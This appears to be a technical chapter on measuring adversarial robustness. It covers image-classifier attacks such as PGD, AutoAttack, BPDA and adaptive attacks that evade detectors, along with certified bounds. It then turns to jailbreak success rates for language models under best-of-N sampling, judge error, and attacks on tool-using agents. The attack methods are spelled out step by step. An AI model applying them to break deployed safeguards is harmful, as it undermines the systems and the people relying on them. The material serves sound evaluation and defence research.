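However, it is hard to build a new version of a model whose mistakes are unrelated to the old one's. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note that models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered inputs. If 60% of mistakes carry over to each new version, an attacker who reuses an old one has a 60% chance of success and may not need to search for another.

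## Bounding the worst case with attacks and proofs

Evaluators can rarely compute robust accuracy exactly. Even for very small neural networks the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Evaluators can, however, compute a figure on each side of it:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of test examples that the model still gets right after the evaluator has searched for a harmful change to the input. Certified accuracy is the share that the model gets right and for which the evaluator has a certificate, meaning a proof that no allowed change to the input alters the answer.

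The attack overturned 300 of the running detector's 925 right answers, so robust accuracy is at most 62.5%. If a verifier, a program that looks for certificates, proves 500 of the other right answers safe, robust accuracy is at least 50%. The remaining 125 cases are undecided, though a better attack or verifier might settle some of them.

One harmful input proves that a model can fail on a given case, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that no such input exists. Uesato and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack is therefore a biased estimate of worst-case accuracy, unlike an ordinary held-out score, which is an unbiased estimate of average accuracy. The bias is always upwards, and adding test examples does not reduce it.

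### Projected gradient descent

Developers train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed, do the same calculation for each pixel of the input, and change the pixels to raise the loss. The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used both to train models and to test them.

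Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, whose photos have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. Each photo consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. The attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to each value.
2. Run the classifier and calculate the gradient, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
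3. Move every value by a small step, such as 2, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Put any value that is now more than 8 from the original back to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 255. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the attack runs out of steps.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and α for the step size, each round replaces x with

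Π(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x))

Suppose one value was originally 100, so it can range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 105. If lowering the value keeps increasing the loss, each step subtracts 2 until it reaches 93. The next step would take it to 91, so the projection raises it to 92.

The linear classifier with 1,000 inputs needed only one step, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD recalculates it at each step. The one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, is much weaker. Carlini and colleagues say that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it to show how linear neural networks are, and that it should not be the only attack in an evaluation.

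PGD can also fail if the evaluator chooses poor settings. Carlini and colleagues found that attacks with a limit of 8 and a step size of 1 usually settle within 100 to 1,000 rounds, but they cite a case that needed a million. They also recommend at least ten random starts, since each search climbs only towards the nearest peak in the loss.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack removes most of these choices by running four attacks in a fixed order without any settings to tune. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), made it the standard test for their public ranking of robust image classifiers. Its attacks are:

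1. PGD with automatic step sizes, using the cross-entropy loss
2. the same search with a loss based on the gaps between the scores for different classes
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a particular wrong class
4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients

Each attack runs only on the examples that the previous ones failed to overturn, and an example counts as robust only if all four fail. The four together can therefore overturn many more answers than the best one alone. Suppose one attack overturns 200 of the detector's correct answers and another overturns 180, with 80 in common. Accuracy is 72.5% under the first and 74.5% under the second, but together they overturn 300 answers and reduce it to 62.5%. Averaging the two accuracies would give 73.5%, which is not the worst case because an attacker can try both.

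The choice of attack still matters in new research. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested a module called A3 that rescales the signals inside a network. They compared it with earlier modules on the same adversarially trained network, using CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255 (8 steps on the brightness scale of 0 to 255). These are some of the results:

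| Network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.0% | 57.0% | 49.1% | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| With CAS | 82.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 43.4% |
| With CIFS | 80.6% | 57.3% | 51.3% | 49.5% | 43.7% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 47.3% |

A3 adds 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack. The two older modules, CAS and CIFS, appear to help under PGD but make the network slightly worse under AutoAttack. All the networks trained on ten-step PGD attacks, which may explain the difference. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack used in its training, so a test with the same attack overstates its robustness.

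### Defences that stopped only weak attacks

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues re-tested five published image defences with stronger attacks, and four lost nearly all their accuracy. The "before" figures come from the team's own reruns of the original kind of evaluation, so they differ slightly from the published ones.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
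| Guided denoiser, which cleans images with a second network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 75% | About 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | About 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | Just under 47% |

The guided denoiser had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks, but none of the attackers knew which defence they were attacking. Even in the evaluation they called white-box, its developers computed adversarial images for the undefended classifier and then passed them through the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network and ran ordinary PGD on it, which reduced accuracy to zero.

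This was an adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Uesato and colleagues also built one against a detector that flags images a generative model considers unlikely. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of images from standard PGD. They then changed the attack's objective to look for images that were both misclassified and likely under the generative model, and the detector caught none of them.

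Adversarial training was a much stronger defense. Uesato and colleagues attacked the trained network with a gradient-free method. This attack succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

### Hidden gradients

Several of these defences had left the harmful inputs in place and only made them hard to find with gradients. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

Suppose a model scores two classes at 2 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gap between the scores has a size of 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12. If the developer multiplies all the model's scores by 100, its answers and the set of harmful inputs stay the same, but the gradient shrinks to 1 / (1 + e²⁰⁰), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD has no direction to move in, so the model looks perfectly robust. AutoAttack's second loss divides one gap between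 scores by another, so multiplying all the scores doesn't affect it.

JPEG compression hides the gradient by rounding numbers. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, and occasionally makes it jump. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the compression normally to get the model's answer but leaves it out when calculating the gradient. This works because a compressed image looks much like the original, so the gradient for one is a good guide to the other.

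Random resizing makes the gradient noisy. Uesato and colleagues calculated it for many random sizes and followed the average direction.

Their gradient-free method, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. The attacker adds a small random pattern of pluses and minuses to the pixels, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the two losses. If the loss is 1.30 with the pattern added and 1.26 with it subtracted, the attacker adds a little of the pattern to the image. Averaging over many patterns gives a usable direction for changing the image. A single random change almost never causes a mistake, as the 1,000-input classifier showed, but how much it changes the loss still helps the attacker.

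SPSA needs far more runs of the model than PGD does. PixelDefend was especially slow to attack because it repeatedly adjusts each image before classifying it. Uesato and colleagues caution that a search with more computation might have found further failures, so PixelDefend's remaining 10% accuracy may also be too high.

### Checking the attack

An evaluator can catch many bad attacks without inventing a better one, because some results are impossible if the attack is working properly. A stronger attacker should never do worse than a weaker one, since the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one's method. Carlini and colleagues list several checks based on this idea:

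| Change to the attack | What should happen to its success rate |
|---|---|
| Many steps instead of one | It rises or stays the same |
| A larger limit on each pixel | It rises |
| No limit at all | It reaches 100% |
| Access to the weights as well as the outputs | It rises or stays the same |
| Twice as many steps, once the search has settled | It stays about the same |

An attack with no limit on how much it can change each pixel must succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A limit of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey. No model can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, so a reported accuracy of 40% would mean that the attack was faulty.

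Croce and colleagues found that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network to more than 10 percentage points below the level reached by AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. This gap suggested that the network's gradients were hidden. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

Carlini and colleagues stress that an evaluation can pass every check and still be wrong. Its attacks might all miss the same weakness, and comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

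### Planting a weakness

A more direct check is to give the attack a model that certainly has a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), developed such a test for image classifiers. For each test image, the evaluator

1. makes some slightly altered copies that are well inside the attack's limit, and one or more copies exactly at the limit
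2. keeps all of the defended network except its last layer
3. trains a new last layer to tell the two groups of copies apart without error
4. runs the original attack on the resulting model, starting from the unaltered image

The new model puts the unaltered image in one class and the copies at the limit in the other, so at least one successful change must exist. If the attack often fails to find one, its failure against the original defence is little evidence that the defence is robust. The evaluator also tries random changes, because the test is useless if the planted weakness is so large that any attack would find it.

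Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed the test. Researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of the two defences had a reported accuracy under attack of 60.15%, but the attack used to test it found the planted weakness in only 4% of images. The cause was a bug that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After the bug was fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test on every image and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector with a reported accuracy of 99%. The original attack did not take the detector into account, and an adaptive attack reduced accuracy to below 12%.

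Two faulty evaluations also passed the test. In the first, the attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this because the new model is always right about the unaltered image. In the second, the planted weakness was too easy to find, and random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

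Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false. They argue that readers should likewise assume a defence doesn't work until its developers have shown that the attack they tested it with was strong enough to reveal a failure.

### The RobustBench leaders

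RobustBench, the public ranking, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The table shows some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 as of April 2, 2026. The newest models on the list date from 2024.

| Rank | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
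| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 16 | WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79 | The 2018 model from Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top network was trained on attacked images, including 300 million synthetic ones. MeanSparse, which is added to the finished network, suppresses small variations in its internal signals. It seems to raise the AutoAttack score by about 1.6 points, but under a PGD attack with BPDA, the modified network scores slightly below the original. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone and names the MeanSparse version as the most robust. MeanSparse's advantage also disappears on CIFAR-100, where another attack lowers its RobustBench score from 44.78% to 42.25%.

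The neural ODE model loses even more accuracy, 7 points. Its developers based it on an existing robust network, and images computed to fool that network also fool the new model. AutoAttack doesn't include this kind of attack because it has no information about which model a defence was based on.

To keep such cases rare, Croce and colleagues exclude defences that usually have zero gradients, give random answers, or run an optimization for each input, as PixelDefend does. They acknowledge that this may bias the ranking. A developer with an excluded defence has to design an adaptive attack for it, because a good score under AutoAttack alone would be weak evidence of its robustness.

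### Interval bounds

A verifier gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It tries to prove that the model's answer stays the same for every allowed change, without testing the changes one at a time. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges through layer by layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use it in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* to train networks that are easier to verify.

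Take a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden values:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network flags a case if the score is above zero. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the hidden values are 1.0 and 0.2 and the score is 0.3, so the network flags the case.

If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Adding the lower ends gives a minimum h₁ of 0.90, and adding the upper ends gives a maximum of 1.10. The lowest possible h₂ is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and the highest is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The score is therefore at least 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.5 = 0.10, which is a certificate that no attack of this size can bring it to zero.

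The same calculation for larger limits gives these results:

| Limit on each input | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lower bound on the score | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.00 to 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.00 to 0.60 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

At a limit of 0.20, an attacker succeeds by lowering x₂ to 0.20. At a limit of 0.10, no attack can succeed, but interval arithmetic can't prove this. Its bound of −0.10 combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.50, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.70, and x₁ can't be both. Interval arithmetic treats the two hidden values as independent even though they depend on the same input, and in a deep network this makes the bounds looser from layer to layer.

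More careful verifiers track such connections. At a limit of 0.10, neither sum inside the brackets can be negative, so the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5. Its lowest value is exactly 0.10, so the case is safe. A verifier can also split the inputs into smaller regions. If it divides the range of x₁ into three equal parts and applies interval arithmetic to each, the lower bound is 0.03 in every part, which also proves the case safe.

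Modern verifiers combine the two techniques. With enough splitting, they can settle every case, but the time required can grow exponentially with network size.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for verification. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst inputs an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Training on interval bounds reduces an upper bound on that loss and favours networks whose intervals stay narrow. Surprisingly, Melis and colleagues report that training with bounds tighter than intervals has consistently given worse results. Earlier researchers attributed this to the tighter bounds being harder to optimize.

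### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into its usual form in 2019, gives certificates for networks that are too large for interval bounds, and it needs only the network's predictions. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy, runs the original network on each one, and returns the most common prediction. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

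Let p be the probability that the original network gives this answer for a noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change to the image with a Euclidean length of less than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

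The formula assumes that the 1% of noisy copies with a different answer are arranged in the way that helps an attacker most. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. The shift does most damage if all the other answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. A boundary with 1% of the cloud beyond it is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the cloud by 1, the boundary is 0.16 from the new centre, and the probability of the original answer falls to 63%. If the attacker moves it by 1.16, the probability falls to 50%, and the most common answer could change. Any other arrangement would leave the original answer at least as likely for the same shift.

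For a deep network, evaluators have to estimate p from a sample, and they use a cautious lower bound. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, p is at least 0.976 with 99.9% confidence, so the certified radius is 0.99 instead of 1.16. Even if all 1,000 agree, the radius is only 1.23. Certifying a radius of 1.9 would take 100,000 noisy copies that all gave the same answer. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

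### What the proofs cover

The two methods prove different things:

| | Interval bounds | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Up to a fixed amount per value | Up to a fixed Euclidean length |
| Model that the proof is about | The network itself | The smoothed classifier |
| Strength of the proof | Certain | Holds with high probability, such as 99.9% |
| Work for each image | About two runs of the network | Thousands of runs |

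A certificate for one kind of change may not cover the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is outside a radius of 1.16. That radius covers changes to every value only up to about 5/255, but it also covers changing a single value from 0 to 1, which a limit of 8/255 per value excludes. Neither certificate is designed for shifting the whole image, even by one pixel.

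Proofs are also limited to the examples that the evaluator checked, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Certified accuracy is therefore still an average over a test set, so it has a margin of error and is vulnerable to distribution shift.

A developer can run a verifier on each new input while the model is in use. The correct label is unknown at that point, so the proof shows only that the model gives the same answer to every input within the limit. If an attacker has altered the input by no more than the limit, the model would have given the same answer to the original, though that answer may still be wrong.

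### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

Melis and colleagues report clean, attacked and certified accuracy for the same models, which shows how far apart the bounds are. In their method, AD-CERT, they first train a "teacher" network on attacked images. They then train a "student" of the same design to match the teacher's answers, even when the student's images are under attack, and add interval bounds to the student's training.

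| Dataset and limit per value | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | About 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Student | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
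| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The bounds for the students are at most 3.3 points apart, and less than one point apart for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the bounds for the teachers are so far apart that the lower one is useless. The certified figures for the teachers are rough because Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images for each teacher. The verifier failed to certify any of them within 1,000 seconds, but ten failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time even if it could certify a quarter of all images.

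The teachers' low certified accuracy doesn't show that they are less robust than the students. Their accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than the students' in three of the four settings, and their true robust accuracy could be close to that. The students have a guarantee, but getting it lowers their clean accuracy by up to 20 points.

The two bounds can also rank models differently. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT had 68.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.2% certified accuracy, while an earlier method, CC-DIST, had 70.0% and 59.8% respectively. CC-DIST's robust accuracy on those images could be anywhere between its two figures, and that range includes both of AD-CERT's, so the results don't show which model is more robust. A developer who needs a guarantee would choose AD-CERT because its certified accuracy is higher.

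When the two bounds nearly meet, worst-case accuracy is known almost exactly. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%. No future attack within the limit can push its accuracy on those test images more than 0.4 points below the AutoAttack figure. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

The best certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from a specially designed network called SortNet. The RobustBench leader has 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same limit. Part of this 33-point gap may come from the leader's much larger network and its 300 million extra training images. If verifiers do as badly on the leader as on the teachers, the proven lower bound on its robust accuracy is close to zero.

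The leader's true figure is probably much nearer to 73.71%. Croce and colleagues consider bounds from attacks typically much tighter than bounds from proofs, and scores for plain adversarial training have fallen little under later attacks. Uesato and colleagues measured 47% for a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose original model still scores 44.04% on RobustBench after years of new attacks.

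## Measuring attacks on language models

Evaluations of image classifiers usually rely on a simple set of perturbations, one correct label for each image, and a gradient-based search that takes little compute. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why evaluations of language models have none of these.

Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, so researchers almost always leave the set of inputs unlimited. This means they can't compare defences by the size of the input change each one withstands. They also have to decide which inputs count as attacks. If a user pastes in a harmful text and the model repeats it, the user has learned nothing new, but Rando and colleagues see no clear standard for excluding such cases.

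A program can check a classifier's answer against a label. But a language model writes free text, many responses to the same request are acceptable, and the developer's rule may be as general as "don't help users harm others". Someone therefore has to read each response and decide whether it breaks the rule. A test can produce thousands of responses, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, do this.

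Finding the worst input is also harder for language models. PGD changes pixel values by tiny amounts, but text consists of separate words and word pieces, which can't be changed that way, and nobody has a formula for harmfulness whose gradient an attack could follow. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. A failed automatic attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

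The evaluator lists goals, meaning things an attacker might want the model to do, in place of a perturbation set and labels. The evaluator then runs an attack for each goal, and a judge decides whether it succeeded. The attack success rate depends on the goals, the attack, the number of attempts and the judge, as well as on the model.

Some researchers think robustness is in one respect a simpler problem for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier has to give each of its labels when that label is correct, whereas a developer may want a language model never to behave in a certain harmful way. But a model that refuses every request meets that standard, so the evaluator also has to measure how useful the model remains, and no single test set covers everything people use it for.

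### One attempt and many

For language models, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals that the attack reaches. ASR@1 allows one attempt per goal, while ASR@N allows N attempts per goal and counts a goal as reached if at least one succeeds. The number of attempts matters because model outputs are usually partly random, and many attacks also vary between attempts.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a single attempt at goal i succeeds. If attempts are independent,

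ASR@1 = the average of pᵢ over all goals

ASR@N = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ over all goals

The first average does not determine the second. Here are two models with the same ASR@1:

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% for a tenth of the goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

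An attacker who keeps trying achieves practically every goal against the first model, but never more than a tenth of them against the second. For a given ASR@1, ASR@N is highest when all goals are equally vulnerable. It is lowest when attacks succeed every time for some goals and never for the others, because further attempts add nothing. If a developer publishes only an ASR@1 of 1%, the ASR@100 could be anywhere between 1% and 63%.

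### Forecasting the rate at 1,000 attempts

Making 1,000 attempts at each of several hundred goals takes a lot of compute. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast the result of 1,000 attempts per goal from about 100.

They assume that the chance of success, θ, varies between goals according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α / (α + β). For a given goal, each attempt is an independent draw that succeeds with probability θ, which statisticians call a Bernoulli trial. The share of goals that the attacker has still not reached after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)ᴺ, which works out as

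1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the formula simplifies to a power law:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

The power law comes from the most resistant goals. After N attempts, the goals that remain are mostly those with a θ below about 1/N. The share of a Beta distribution below a small value t is proportional to t^α, so the share of goals remaining is proportional to (1/N)^α. Once N is well above β, making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by 10^(−α), which is 0.1 if α is 1 and 0.79 if α is 0.1. The success rate therefore approaches 100% faster when α is larger, although a remark in the paper mistakenly says the opposite.

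Two Beta distributions with an average of 1% show how much α matters:

| Parameters | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |

To make a forecast, the evaluator counts the successes in n attempts at each goal and finds the α and β under which those counts are most likely. The method that worked best for Feng and colleagues then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extend it:

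ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In one test, the attack had failed to reach about 23% of the goals after 100 attempts, and α was about 0.33. For 1,000 attempts, the formula multiplies the 23% by 0.1^0.33, or about 0.47, which leaves about 11% unreached. The forecast success rate was 89.4%, and the measured rate was 92.6%.

Their baseline treats each goal's observed success rate as its true chance of success per attempt. A goal with one success in 100 attempts gets a 1% chance, which makes at least one success in 1,000 attempts almost certain. A goal with no successes gets a chance of zero, so the baseline predicts that it will never be achieved. The share of goals forecast to be achieved within 1,000 attempts is therefore practically the same as the share already achieved within 100.

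Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. These are five of the 12 combinations:

| Attack method | Target model | Judge | Measured ASR@1000 | Baseline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench Classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench Classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
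| Augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | LLM Classifier | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench Classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | LLM Classifier | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

Across all 12 combinations, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and the baseline by 12.04. The 1.66 figure matches the individual errors and the paper's abstract, but the paper's introduction gives 1.25. The largest forecast error was six points, in the third row.

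The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three test cases, the forecasts for a 95% success rate, based on 200 attempts per goal, were 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The model is weaker at larger numbers of attempts, because a Beta distribution gives no goal a chance of exactly zero and so the forecast always climbs towards 100%. In the earlier example, where nine tenths of the goals are out of reach, the true rate stops at 10%. One hundred attempts can't distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in 10,000, since all hundred would also fail for 99% of the goals with a one in 10,000 chance. The tests support forecasts for ten times as many attempts as were measured, but they provide little evidence about a million attempts.

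The fitted α is specific to one combination of goals, attack, model and judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change with the mix of goals. They also assume that attempts are independent, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures.

### Rankings that reverse

Success rates grow at different speeds as the number of attempts increases, so the attack that does better with one attempt may do worse with many. Suppose one attack always works on 40% of goals and never on the others, while a second has a 10% chance of working on each attempt at any goal. The first is four times as successful with one attempt, but the second overtakes it at the fifth.

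Feng and colleagues found such a reversal against GPT-4.1-mini. Augmentation had a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM but a higher ASR@15, and at 1,000 attempts it led by 17 points. The forecasts in the table imply an α of about 0.33 for Augmentation and 0.15 for ADV-LLM. An evaluator who compared the two at a single attempt would have been wrong about which works better for an attacker with a hundred attempts. Rankings of models by how well they resist one attack can be wrong in the same way.

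### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. They liken violating the first condition to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

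A published comparison of two attack methods on a Llama 2 model reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The rival got one response for each goal, while the new method got 392. These were eight responses under each of 49 settings of the model, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge. If each response had just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

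Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses under each setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra attempts. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose under those that make a model's responses more varied. Under these more varied settings, some requests became less likely to succeed, but more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. That shift barely changes ASR@1, but it makes the model more like the one in the first row of the table of two models with an ASR@1 of 1%, where every goal can be reached with enough attempts.

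Allowing many attempts can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests, and for 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. An earlier study with the same requests and model had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, with about 50 attempts each. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, an attack that uses many attempts should have to outperform repeating the unaltered request the same number of times.

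Those 160 requests also show that a list of goals can include requests a model is allowed to answer. They were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, and the earlier study reported success rates of over 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. A high success rate on such a list partly measures how often the model answers acceptable questions.

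The judge can distort a comparison even if the goals and the number of attempts match. A judge is a detector of harmful responses, so it has a recall r and a specificity s. If a is the true success rate at one attempt, the measured rate is on average

r × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a recall of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system's responses, and a recall of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the second's. The second system looks less safe only because the judge misses fewer successful attacks on it and raises more false alarms.

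An evaluator who knows r and s for each system can solve the equation for a, just as a developer can recover the prevalence under label shift. For the first system, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 50%. To find r and s, people have to label a sample of responses from each system, and from each attack method if the evaluator is comparing attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report how accurate the judge is on each model. One study they cite noticed that its judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

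### How scoring changes the rate

Attacks on AI agents, which write text and also use tools, sometimes leave evidence that a program can check. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks on models that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The paper compares two ways of scoring whether six kinds of attack succeeded. One applies fixed checks to the execution record, such as whether the model made a forbidden tool call, and the other uses a language model as judge.

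| Model | Fixed checks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The judge gave a higher rate than the fixed check for every model, and the most vulnerable model was Gemini 3.1 by one method and Grok 4.3 by the other. However, each rate comes from only 30 trials, so a single trial changes it by 3.3 percentage points. The two methods also measure different things. A fixed check can miss a success that doesn't leave the expected trace, while a judge may misinterpret the record. In a larger comparison of 1,892 trials, two language-model judges agreed on 84.2% of verdicts.

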